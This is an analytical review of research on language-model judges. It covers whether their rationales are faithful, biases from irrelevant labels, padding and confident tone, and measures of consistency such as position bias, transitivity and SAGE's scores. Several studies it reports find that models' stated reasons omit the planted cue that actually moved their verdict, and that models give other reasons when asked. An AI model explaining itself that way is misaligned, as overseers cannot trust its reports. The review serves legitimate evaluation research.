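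In 2025 there was little evidence that a judge's stated reasons are the reasons for its verdict. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites four studies of self-explaining judges, none of which tested this. One checked whether the rationales were coherent, another checked whether they were consistent and stable, and the other two did not evaluate them. In measurement theory, which social scientists use to assess tests and surveys, such work establishes face validity, meaning that the results look plausible. Language models meet this standard easily, because their output tends to look plausible even when it is wrong. The critique doesn't show that rationales are unfaithful, and it rests on a selection of frequently cited papers rather than a complete survey.

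A rationale written before the verdict can be a reason for it, but something else may have shaped the rationale. For example, a judge biased towards longer answers can write a rationale that supports the longer answer without mentioning length, and the verdict will then follow from that rationale.

### Changing the labels and keeping the texts

Nobody can list every feature of a text that might have moved a judge, which makes faithfulness hard to test directly. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, test something narrower. They hold the texts X fixed, change an irrelevant cue C, such as a label that names the author, and check whether the ranking r keeps the same probabilities:

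Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

They require measurable properties of the explanation to be stable in the same way. They call this cue invariance and describe it as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. If a label changes the verdict while the texts stay the same, a rationale that discusses only the texts is incomplete.

Five small open models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each judged 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries in a pair as paraphrases of each other, so that neither was much better than the other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

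Each pair of summaries appeared under several conditions. In one, the summaries had no labels. In others, one summary was labeled as written by a language model and the other as produced by a traditional program, which builds a summary by extracting sentences. Tapwal and colleagues call one assignment of these labels "true" and the reverse "flipped", although "true" means little when the same model wrote both texts. They also tried badges that carried no information. In the last condition, the judge gave a verdict with flipped labels, then saw the correction and judged again.

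They compared three protocols. The direct judge gives a verdict and two to four sentences of explanation. The criteria judge has to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before it decides. The third protocol, Proof-Before-Preference, fixes the evidence before scoring. The judge first writes notes on each criterion and supports each note with a quotation, but may not give a verdict at this stage. It then uses only those notes to score both summaries from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and the totals decide the ranking.

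After the labels were corrected, the direct judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts, and the criteria judges changed between 76% and 82%. The judges with locked evidence changed between 5% and 22%. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that the labels drove the verdicts in the first two protocols and that evidence locking largely prevents this.

The detailed counts make the conclusion harder to accept. The table shows how often the direct judges chose candidate 1, which had the language-model label in the "true" condition, and how often they changed their verdicts after the correction.

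| Direct judge | Chose candidate 1, no labels | With "true" labels | With flipped labels | Changed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 of 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 83% |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 82% |

A judge that favours whatever has the language-model label should move to candidate 2 when the labels swap. None of the five did. The summary measure in the study, label anchoring, reflects the same oddity. It takes all the movement away from the verdicts without labels and calculates what share went in the direction of the label:

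anchoring = towards the label / (towards the label + against it + into ties)

For the direct judges, the value is 1.00 with true labels and about 0 with flipped labels. If the judges were simply following the labels, the value would be high in both cases.

Several other explanations fit better. Labels of any kind may push a small model towards the first option, perhaps because the prompt lists the verdict for candidate 1 first among the permitted outputs. The uninformative badges had a similar effect on Gemma, Mistral and Zephyr, which chose candidate 1 at least 920 times, but Qwen chose it only 230 times. However, Tapwal and colleagues randomised the order of the summaries, which should cancel a preference for the first position if they recorded verdicts by summary rather than by position. The flipped labels may also not have reached the judges as intended, since the description of that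 condition still gives candidate 1 as the language model's text and candidate 2 as the traditional program's.

Correcting the labels changed 76% of Mistral's verdicts. It should have changed none, because Mistral chose candidate 1 every time with flipped labels and every time with true ones. The second request itself may have caused the changes, if the model treats a correction as a hint that its answer was wrong. The study has no control group that judged twice with the same labels, which would have shown whether this happened.

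One finding holds despite these doubts. The direct judges split their choices about evenly without labels, but chose candidate 1 between 75% and 100% of the time with them. The qualities the judges attributed to candidate 1 can't explain this shift, because the texts were the same in both cases.

Tapwal and colleagues also measured how much the explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same, but these figures are hard to interpret. They report a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 for identical texts to 1 for opposite ones. Unrelated texts would score about 0.5, so two explanations of the same verdict should hardly ever score that high. The reported number may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure they also define.

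### Padding, confidence and locked evidence

In two further tests, Tapwal and colleagues changed the style of one summary, padding it with fluent repetition in one test and rewriting it in a more assertive tone in the other. The criteria judges were the most susceptible, with anchoring between 0.90 and 0.97 for both changes, compared with 0.35 to 0.70 for the direct judges and at most 0.18 with locked evidence. These values mainly describe the direction of the movement, not its size. The share of verdicts that moved towards the altered summary was 8 to 14 percentage points for the criteria judges, 4 to 11 for the direct judges and at most 2 with locked evidence.

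Surprisingly, padding succeeds even with a judge whose criteria include conciseness. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earns extra credit under headings such as fluency. A list of criteria gives the judge more headings under which to reward style, and the rationale then reads like a careful assessment. About 50% to 70% of the explanations from judges given criteria used language that matched the planted cue, such as describing length as thoroughness. But these judges may not have reasoned before choosing a verdict, because the prompt printed in the study has them give the verdict before the explanation.

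Evidence locking looks much better, partly because it produces ties. Without labels, it declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases, compared with 71% to 84% for the criteria judges and none for the direct judges. A tie is usually the right verdict on these pairs, as the two human checkers confirmed. A judge that returns a tie before and after a correction also counts as stable. For practical use, the protocol must still find a winner where one exists. The five models chose a language model's summaries over those of traditional programs in at least 97% of cases, but Tapwal and colleagues do not name the protocol behind those figures.

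The lock is also weaker than its name suggests, because the printed prompt shows the judge the labels together with the texts and only instructs it to use its notes alone. A stricter version would pass just the notes to a second model for scoring. Even then, the first model could choose quotations that favour one side. The advantage of quotations is that a reader can look each one up, unlike a general remark about clarity.

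The study covers only summaries, reports no confidence intervals and does not repeat the runs with different random seeds. A more basic limit is that tests of cue invariance check only whether a judge ignores changes that don't matter, when it must also respond to those that do. A judge that called every pair a tie would pass every such test, but its rationales would be worthless.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests whether a judge's verdict changes when the correct verdict does. It takes conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, with one grading criterion each. The criterion stays fixed while the answer changes so that the correct verdict reverses. The judge reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 such pairs. When a judge like this explains that an answer meets the criterion, the explanation is doubtful, because the judge often gives the same verdict to an answer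 that doesn't.

### Influences that rationales leave out

If an irrelevant label sways a judge, a faithful rationale should mention the label. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, counted how often rationales do. Six judges, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen3-235B, compared 100 pairs of answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. The prompt gave each text an invented label, such as a writing date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other. The researchers then swapped the two labels and measured the change in how often the judges chose the first text.

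On the creative texts, the dates moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 16, always towards the text labelled as new. Neither judge mentioned a date in any rationale. Labelling one author as educated and the other as uneducated moved Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points, and 13% of its rationales mentioned education. Labels for the author's gender had little effect and never appeared in a rationale.

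On the factual questions, rationales from Qwen3-235B and Gemma-3-27B mentioned the dates more often, in 57% and 46% of cases, but the dates still shifted the models' choices by 32 and 37 points. On the same questions, 46% of Qwen's rationales and 25% of Gemma's mentioned the author's ethnicity, although it shifted Qwen's choices by only 3 points and Gemma's not at all. These shifts are net figures, so changes in opposite directions would cancel. An auditor who searched the rationales for irrelevant influences would have suspected Qwen and Gemma of an ethnic bias that their choices barely show, and would have missed Claude 3 Haiku's preference for recent dates.

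The design makes the judge somewhat less likely to mention the label. The judge gives its choice before its reason, and it is told to explain briefly why the chosen response is better, which calls for the merits of the text rather than an account of how the judge decided. Marioriyad and colleagues also count mentions across all verdicts, including those that the label did not change, so a rate of 5% is hard to interpret, though a rate of zero alongside a shift of 71 points is not. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with a similar design, also found that rationales rarely mention the planted label and usually credit the content instead.

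Models do not reliably disclose the influence when asked directly why they answered as they did, either. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B, three open models that think before they answer. They asked for lists on which one name almost always appears, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Then they planted a sentence in the model's thinking that gave a reason to leave that name out. Across 50 such questions, the expected name appeared in more than 99% of lists without the planted sentence and in 7% to 44% with it, depending on the model and the reason.

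This confirms that the thinking influences the answer, as the defender of rationales would expect. But when Hao and colleagues asked why Einstein's name was missing, the models often gave a reason other than the planted one, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists. The three models disclosed the planted reason in 1% to 18% of cases when it was a hatred of humans, and in 14% to 71% when it was a mild one, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups. These averages somewhat understate disclosure because they include lists on which the planted sentence had no effect, especially for DeepSeek-R1, which often kept the name. The models were also making lists, not judging, but a reasoning judge that thinks at length and then prints a short rationale works in much the same way, and its rationale may omit the step that decided the verdict.

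### What readers do with the reasons

An unfaithful rationale could still be useful if it helped people catch wrong verdicts. No experiment seems to have tested this with a judge that compares two answers. The nearest is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking. Its model searches the web, quotes what it finds, reasons about each claim and decides whether a sentence is accurate, so it is in effect a judge that scores one text at a time. Different groups of people saw different parts of the model's output before judging the sentence themselves. The analysis covers 280 sentences that the model was unsure about and judged correctly about 60% of the time.

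Without help, people ruled correctly on 71.3% of the sentences that the model got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. People who saw the model's evidence, reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the model was right, but did significantly worse than the unaided group when it was wrong. Those who saw only the search results and quotations scored 79.3% when the model was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. Neither reasoning without a verdict nor a verdict alone significantly misled people. They were misled when a verdict came with supporting material, as it does when a judge gives a rationale.

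Once people from the same pool had more practice, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate than they were with no help.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. Half the answers were wrong, and the graduates mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves.

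| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full thinking | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support a weaker claim. Arguments for the answer mainly led people to accept more right answers. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54.2% to 58.0%, which could easily be chance, since each group had 25 people who saw four wrong answers each. Giving arguments on both sides looks promising, because it was the only kind of help that clearly raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, though the sample was just as small.

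The clearest evidence on plausibility comes from another question in the study, which asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer. They found the model's own thinking helpful 56.5% of the time. They found the arguments for the answer helpful most often, 83% of the time, although a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written those arguments after DeepSeek-R1 answered, and they had no connection with its reasoning.

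A harder test of an explanation is whether it helps a reader predict what the judge will do next. Someone who has read that a judge values detail should be able to predict its verdict on a new pair, and will fail if the judge actually goes by length. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies this test to ordinary questions, in part with GPT-4.1 as the reader. On one set of related questions, GPT-3.5's explanations raised the share of its answers that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly from 44.5% to 58.6%. Most of the gain came from GPT-4.1 making a prediction more often, 76% of the time instead of 61%. The accuracy of those predictions rose only from 73% to 77%.

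Other experiments with people are more favourable to explanations. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), participants saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions where its confidence was low, each with a brief explanation. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's answer was right and did not fall when it was wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports gains in both cases on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With a language model's explanation, people agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% when they saw only the answers. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers assessing how far to trust someone were about 29% more accurate and about 25% more confident with a model's explanations.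 That result doesn't separate out the cases where the model was wrong, so the extra confidence may not always have been justified.

The difference may depend on whether the reader can check the explanation. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test the argument for an answer, so a reader can spot a bad explanation. A participant who can't do the physics can judge the explanation only by its tone, and a fact-checker who accepts the model's reasoning may skip the search that would refute it. If this is right, a judge's rationale should help most when it concerns something visible in the two answers, such as a missed instruction, and least when it concerns a long calculation or an obscure fact, which are the cases where people most want a judge.

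People who review verdicts all day may stop checking them. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls this the rubber-stamp effect and proposes two ways to measure it. Researchers can compare the labels people assign on their own with the labels they approve after seeing a model's, or they can plant known errors among the verdicts and count how many the reviewers flag. The missing experiment is to plant wrong verdicts in a pairwise judge's output and show the rationales to half of the reviewers.

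## What it means for a judge to be consistent, and why that is not accuracy

Testing a judge's consistency is much easier than testing whether its reasons are faithful. A researcher repeats a question, changes only things that should not matter, and counts how often the verdict changes. The judge doesn't have to explain itself. The researcher doesn't need to know which answer is better, so the count can't show that a verdict is right.

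### Four ways a judge can contradict itself

The simplest test of consistency is to send a judge the same prompt several times. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, did this with 16 judges at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next token. On a scale where 1 means that a judge always agrees with itself, the judges averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. Higher temperatures add randomness, and Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but sometimes only 70% at temperature 1.

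A judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still depend on the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 16 judges, at 0.992, yet its choices on MT-Bench were 19 percentage points from an even split between the two positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and was 12.5 points from an even split. When the answers were swapped, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, than on MT-Bench.

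With three or more answers, a judge can also violate transitivity. It may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. Or it may call A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefer A to C. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found such violations in 15.2% of the small groups of answers that Llama-3.1-70B compared. Most involved ties rather than cycles. However, the study's program recorded a tie whenever the judge's verdict changed when the two answers were swapped, so position bias probably caused many of these violations.

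A judge's scores can also contradict its comparisons. *TrustJudge* counts a conflict when the answer with the higher score doesn't win the direct comparison, or when two answers with equal scores don't tie. Llama-3.1-70B's scores and comparisons conflicted on 23.3% of pairs.

Improving one kind of consistency can make another worse. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased violations of transitivity. Wang and colleagues, in their study of the judgment distribution, also found more violations when judges reasoned before comparing answers, even though the reasoning made the judges more accurate in that test.

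### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory distinguishes random from systematic error. Random error makes repeated measurements differ, and a measure with little of it is reliable. Systematic error pushes every measurement in the same direction. A measure is valid if its results reflect the quality it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* applies this distinction to judges and points out that research has concentrated on their reliability.

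In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) gives a clear case of systematic error. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten claims that a complete answer would contain. It gave credit for 10.4% of the claims missing from the answers but overlooked only 0.1% of those present. Averaging many runs of such a lenient judge would not remove the leniency.

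Position bias is also a systematic error, and it shows up as inconsistency only when a researcher swaps the order of the answers. A judge biased towards confident writing can pass this test, because it prefers the more confident answer in either position.

Some reliability statistics depend more on the answers being judged than on the judge. Zhu calculated KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a test identify who did well. It was 0.52 for both Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and the correct verdicts, so the judge's errors do not explain this seemingly poor result. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate at 4.7%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers differed in quality. When all the answers are about equally good, even a perfect judge gets a low value.

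Most researchers assess a judge's validity by comparing its verdicts with human ratings. A more repeatable judge can agree less with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges graded each answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B was exactly consistent in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, but Qwen's scores were closer to human ratings. On maths questions, LLaMA's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.03 and Qwen's at 0.51.

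Agreement among several judges doesn't show that their scores are valid either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, grade legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but they did not show the same agreement with the annotators' average score. Models with similar training may share the same tendencies.

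Even a close match with human ratings shows only what *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* calls convergent validity, which means that one measure agrees with another that researchers already trust. That agreement is only as good as the trusted measure, and the two may not even measure the same quality. SummEval's raters judged fluency by considering whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, and they rated five summaries side by side on a five-point scale. One later study gave its judge a different definition of fluency and a three-point scale, and another asked only which summary was "more fluent".

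The size of the agreement depends on how researchers count it. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's choices on MT-Bench 84.9% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.511. Kappa corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues attribute the whole gap to chance, which they put at about one third on this benchmark. With that value, however, the formula gives (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from pairs that people called a tie, which the percentage leaves out.

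### SAGE's two measures

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* proposes testing judges without human ratings, on the grounds that people are inconsistent too. In its test, SAGE, the judge sees every pair of n answers to a question Q, in both orders. The verdict when answer i comes first and answer j second is yᵢⱼ, which is 1 if the judge prefers i, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. A judge that ignores the order always gives yᵢⱼ = −yⱼᵢ.

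Intra-pair instability, or IPI, is the share of pairs for which this fails:

IPI(Q) = 1 / (n(n − 1)/2) · Σ 1[yᵢⱼ ≠ −yⱼᵢ], summed over pairs with i < j

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Weak total order violation, or TOV, is the smallest number of verdicts that one would have to change to make them all fit a single ranking:

TOV(Q) = min over O of Σ 1[yᵢⱼ ≠ pᵢⱼ], summed over all i ≠ j

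O is any possible ranking of the answers, with ties allowed, and pᵢⱼ is the verdict that ranking implies. The sum covers both orders of each pair, so reversing a preference that the judge held in both orders counts as two changes.

Three answers give three pairs and six verdicts. Consider three invented judges:

| Judge | IPI | TOV | Correct verdicts if the true ranking is A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
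| Prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, in both orders | 0 | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| Always picks the first answer | 1 | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| Always declares a tie | 0 | 0 | 0 of 6 |

The judge with the cycle prefers the same answer after every swap, so its IPI is 0. Reversing its preference for C over A in both orders produces a proper ranking, so its TOV is 2. The judge that always picks the first answer prefers a different answer after every swap, so its IPI is 1. One verdict in each of the three pairs has to change, so its TOV is 3. The judge that always declares a tie implies a ranking in which all the answers are equal, so it has the best possible score on both measures, even though every verdict is wrong.

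### What thirteen judges and twenty people did

SAGE has 650 questions from RewardBench 2 and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each question has two sets of six answers. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers, from Gemini-2.5-Pro down to a Llama with one billion parameters. In the hard set, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six. Judging the easy set resembles ranking models for a leaderboard, while judging the hard set resembles training a model or picking the best of several drafts, where a judge must tell similar answers from one model apart.

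Six answers make 15 pairs, so each set requires 19,500 verdicts from a judge. A run costs less than $7 with a cheap model. Graduate-level researchers who compared a sample of the pairs took 7.3 minutes per pair on the easy set and 10.4 on the hard set. Replacing the hard answers with ones from Qwen3-235B changed a judge's scores by about 0.5%, so the difficulty doesn't seem to come from Gemini's style.

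The table shows the averages for all thirteen judges and for people. Lower values of IPI and TOV are better. The last column gives the share of hard pairs on which a judge's scores agreed with its direct comparison.

| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard | Scores match comparisons, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.091 | 4.079 | 32.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.087 | 0.269 | 1.326 | 4.350 | 31.5% |
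| Qwen3-235B | 0.098 | 0.331 | 1.485 | 5.183 | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.126 | 0.388 | 1.919 | 6.078 | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.115 | 0.396 | 1.759 | 6.362 | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.162 | 0.413 | 2.448 | 6.435 | 28.8% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.133 | 0.415 | 2.091 | 6.571 | 31.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.158 | 6.700 | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.467 | 2.380 | 7.446 | 20.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.279 | 0.464 | 4.430 | 7.687 | 38.4% |
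| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.160 | 0.460 | 2.485 | 7.756 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.502 | 2.496 | 7.865 | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.410 | 8.869 | 40.3% |
| People | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.239 | 6.523 | – |

Instability nearly triples from the easy set to the hard one. The abstract of *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that the top models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, fail on nearly a quarter of difficult cases. That figure is about right for Gemini-2.5-Pro, but GPT-5-Chat contradicted itself on 44% of the hard pairs. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

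The contradictions on hard pairs come mostly from the order of the answers, not from chance. When the researchers gave a judge 800 pairs 20 times each, they estimated that a single verdict matches the judge's usual one at least 97% of the time. At that rate, random variation would produce contradictions in at most about 6% of pairs. Changing the temperature also made almost no difference to two Qwen3 judges.

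TOV adds less to IPI than its definition suggests. Each pair with contradictory verdicts adds at least one change to TOV, so with 15 pairs TOV is at least 15 times IPI. Across the thirteen judges, this minimum accounts for 94% of TOV on the hard set and more than 97% on the easy set. A judge's TOV is mainly another count of the pairs on which order changed its verdict, with a small addition for cycles and other conflicts between pairs.

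People scored 0.332 on the hard set, worse than Gemini-2.5-Pro's 0.250, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* takes this as evidence that human ratings are an unreliable gold standard. But the two scores aren't comparable, because the human score measures how often two people disagree and Gemini's measures how often one model disagrees with itself. Twenty graduate students judged a sample of 50 questions, and no student saw both orders of the same pair of answers, so nobody could repeat a remembered verdict. A fair test would show the same person both orders some weeks apart, or compare the people with pairs of different models.

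People's TOV on the hard set is also about 1.5 above the minimum implied by their IPI, a larger gap than for any of the models. One would expect such a gap when combining verdicts from people with different tastes, since each person's ranking may be consistent even though the combined verdicts fit no single ranking.

SAGE ranks the judges differently when it compares their scores with their direct choices. Each judge scored every answer twice, and the researchers checked whether the answer with the higher average also won the direct comparison. Agreement on the easy set ranged from 46% for Claude 3 Haiku to 78% for GPT-5-Chat. No judge exceeded 42% on the hard set. Llama-3.1-8B, the judge most affected by the order of the answers, came third on this measure, and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the least affected, came eighth.

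Ties probably lower these rates. Six good answers from the same model will often earn the same score, and if the judge then picks a winner in a direct comparison, that counts as a mismatch. Counting ties also sharply lowered GPT-4's agreement on MT-Bench. SAGE doesn't report results with and without ties separately, so a rate of 33% may reflect a coarse scoring scale as much as inconsistent judgments.

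### Does inconsistency set a minimum number of errors?

SAGE argues that TOV is a lower bound on a judge's errors. If the answers have a true ranking, the judge's errors are the verdicts that differ from it. TOV is the number of verdicts that differ from the ranking closest to them. The true ranking can't be closer than that, so the judge has made at least TOV errors. Six answers produce 30 verdicts, so dividing TOV by 30 gives a minimum error rate. On the hard verdicts, this is 13.6% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 29.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

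The argument is valid, but it puts no upper limit on a judge's errors. A judge that ranks every set of answers backwards has a TOV of 0 and is always wrong. A low TOV therefore doesn't show that a judge is accurate, though a high one can be enough to reject it.

The argument also assumes that a true ranking exists, which is reasonable for solutions to a maths problem but less so for matters of taste. Wang and colleagues and Xu, Ruis and colleagues both note that human preferences can be intransitive. This can happen even if every individual is consistent. Suppose one reader ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A judge that predicted the majority's choice perfectly would have a TOV of 2 without making an error. Defining the true ranking by a single numerical score avoids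 this, but then the judge has to predict the score instead of the majority's choice.

Ties cause a similar difficulty. A careful judge might notice no difference between A and B, or between B and C, but still see that A is better than C, because two small differences can add up to a noticeable one. SAGE counts this as a violation because it requires ties to be transitive too.

The evidence that inconsistent judges are also less accurate comes from comparing the thirteen models. The rank correlation with error rate on RewardBench 2 was 0.879 for TOV scores and 0.890 for IPI scores. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the figures were 0.791 and 0.802. These correlations are strong, but they don't test the lower bound, which concerns a judge's verdicts on one set of answers. Under the printed prompt for RewardBench 2, the judge instead picks the best of four answers. The models also range from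 Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini-2.5-Pro. Stronger models tend to do better on every test, so two measures can correlate across such a range even if neither distinguishes well between models of similar ability.

### Contradictions on close pairs

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that such measures give the most weight to the comparisons that matter least. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, the formula reward models use, with a strength for each text in place of the reward. If two texts' strengths differ by 0.1, the better text should win about 52% of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. Reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood, which measures how well the strengths explain the verdicts, by exactly the difference in strength. A reversal on a close pair is therefore almost as likely as the original verdict and has little effect on the ranking, while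 a reversal on a distant pair is strong evidence of a mistake.

In a simulation, Brocai and Becker created judges that each agreed with human choices on 60% of pairs but differed in which pairs they got wrong. The rankings became much less accurate as the errors moved from close pairs to distant ones.

They then tested six small judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma-3-4B, on 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by readability and on 200 student essays with human grades. Inconsistency was concentrated on close pairs. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its choice after the order was swapped on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Xu, Ruis and colleagues had found a similar pattern in transitivity. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts violated transitivity on 4.0% of instructions when the three models being compared clearly differed in strength, and on 8.5%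 when they were close. Some violations remained even where swapping the order changed no verdict, so position bias wasn't the only cause.

On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its choice only 22% of the time when the order of the two texts was swapped, and whenever it contradicted itself, it had picked the first text in both orders. Yet the ranking built from its verdicts had a correlation of 0.676 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano kept its choice 78% of the time, but its correlation of 0.691 was not statistically significantly higher. Combining the two orders turns Gemma's contradictions into ties, so the ranking is determined by pairs of texts that are far apart in quality. Showing Gemma each pair only once would not give this protection.

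Across the six judges and two collections, the correlation between consistency and the accuracy of the ranking depended heavily on the pairs that Brocai and Becker counted:

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy of the ranking | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency on distant pairs | 0.897 | 0.001 |
| Consistency on all pairs | 0.559 | 0.198 |
| Consistency on close pairs | 0.245 | 0.892 |
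| Violations of transitivity | −0.608 | 0.174 |

Violations of transitivity were strongly correlated (0.928) with inconsistency after a swap. None of the judges produced a cycle, and nearly all the violations involved ties. Brocai and Becker conclude that intransitivity is a weak guide for choosing a judge, since it largely repeats what the swap test measures. SAGE's figures also support this conclusion, because TOV adds little to IPI.

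The evidence against the other measures is weaker. Twelve data points from six small judges are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and correlations of 0.559 and −0.608 would be useful if they held up in a larger sample. Brocai and Becker acknowledge the small sample but argue that a measure this noisy can't guide the choice of a judge in practice. Both collections also come from schools, and their texts often vary more in quality than the answers of competing chatbots do.

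Whether errors on close pairs are harmless depends on what the ranking is for. In a ranking of 200 essays, each essay is compared many times, and contradictions between neighbours largely average out. Xu, Ruis and colleagues saw some of this averaging when they compared 20 chatbots, where the violations on individual instructions produced no cycle among the models' overall win rates. But when they ranked every model by its win rate against a single baseline, as many leaderboards do, only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever baseline they chose. A judge that picks the best of several drafts gives one verdict on answers of similar quality, so its errors can't average out, and SAGE's hard set is the more relevant test for that use.

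Consistency on distant pairs was the best predictor, but measuring it requires knowing which pairs are distant. Brocai and Becker used human ratings to identify them, an expense SAGE was designed to avoid. SAGE's easy set could be a substitute because its six answers come from models whose difference in strength is already known, although a weak model sometimes writes the better answer.

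## Training and scoring methods that make a judge more consistent

A developer can get more consistent verdicts by asking a judge several times and combining its replies, or by training the judge. Since a consistent verdict can still be wrong, a fair test of these methods also has to count the pairs of answers that the judge gets wrong whichever answer comes first.

### Asking in both orders

The simplest method is to show the judge each pair of answers twice, once with A first and once with B first. If the judge picks the same answer both times, that answer wins. Otherwise the program records a tie. The result can't depend on the order, however biased the judge is, but each comparison takes two calls instead of one.

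Requiring the same verdict in both orders turns position bias into ties rather than removing it. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 answer pairs from maths, coding and similar tests where one answer is known to be right. The judge was right 54.7% of the time in one order and 54.1% in the other, but right in both orders on only 30.2% of pairs. It changed its verdict on 44.1%, so a program that requires agreement would have no winner for those pairs. The accuracy figures also imply that the judge was wrong in both orders on 21.4% of pairs, which means fewer than 60% of its stable verdicts were right.

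Each call to the judge can produce its own rationale. When the verdicts differ and the result counts as a tie, the reader gets an argument for each answer but none for the tie. This is an awkward explanation of the result, but the reader can see that either rationale alone would have sounded settled.

### Asking many times

Repeated sampling runs the same prompt many times at a higher temperature and takes the majority verdict or the average score. It removes random variation but not systematic errors such as position bias. Random variation causes few of the contradictions on SAGE's hard pairs, so the gains for judges that compare answers are likely to be modest.

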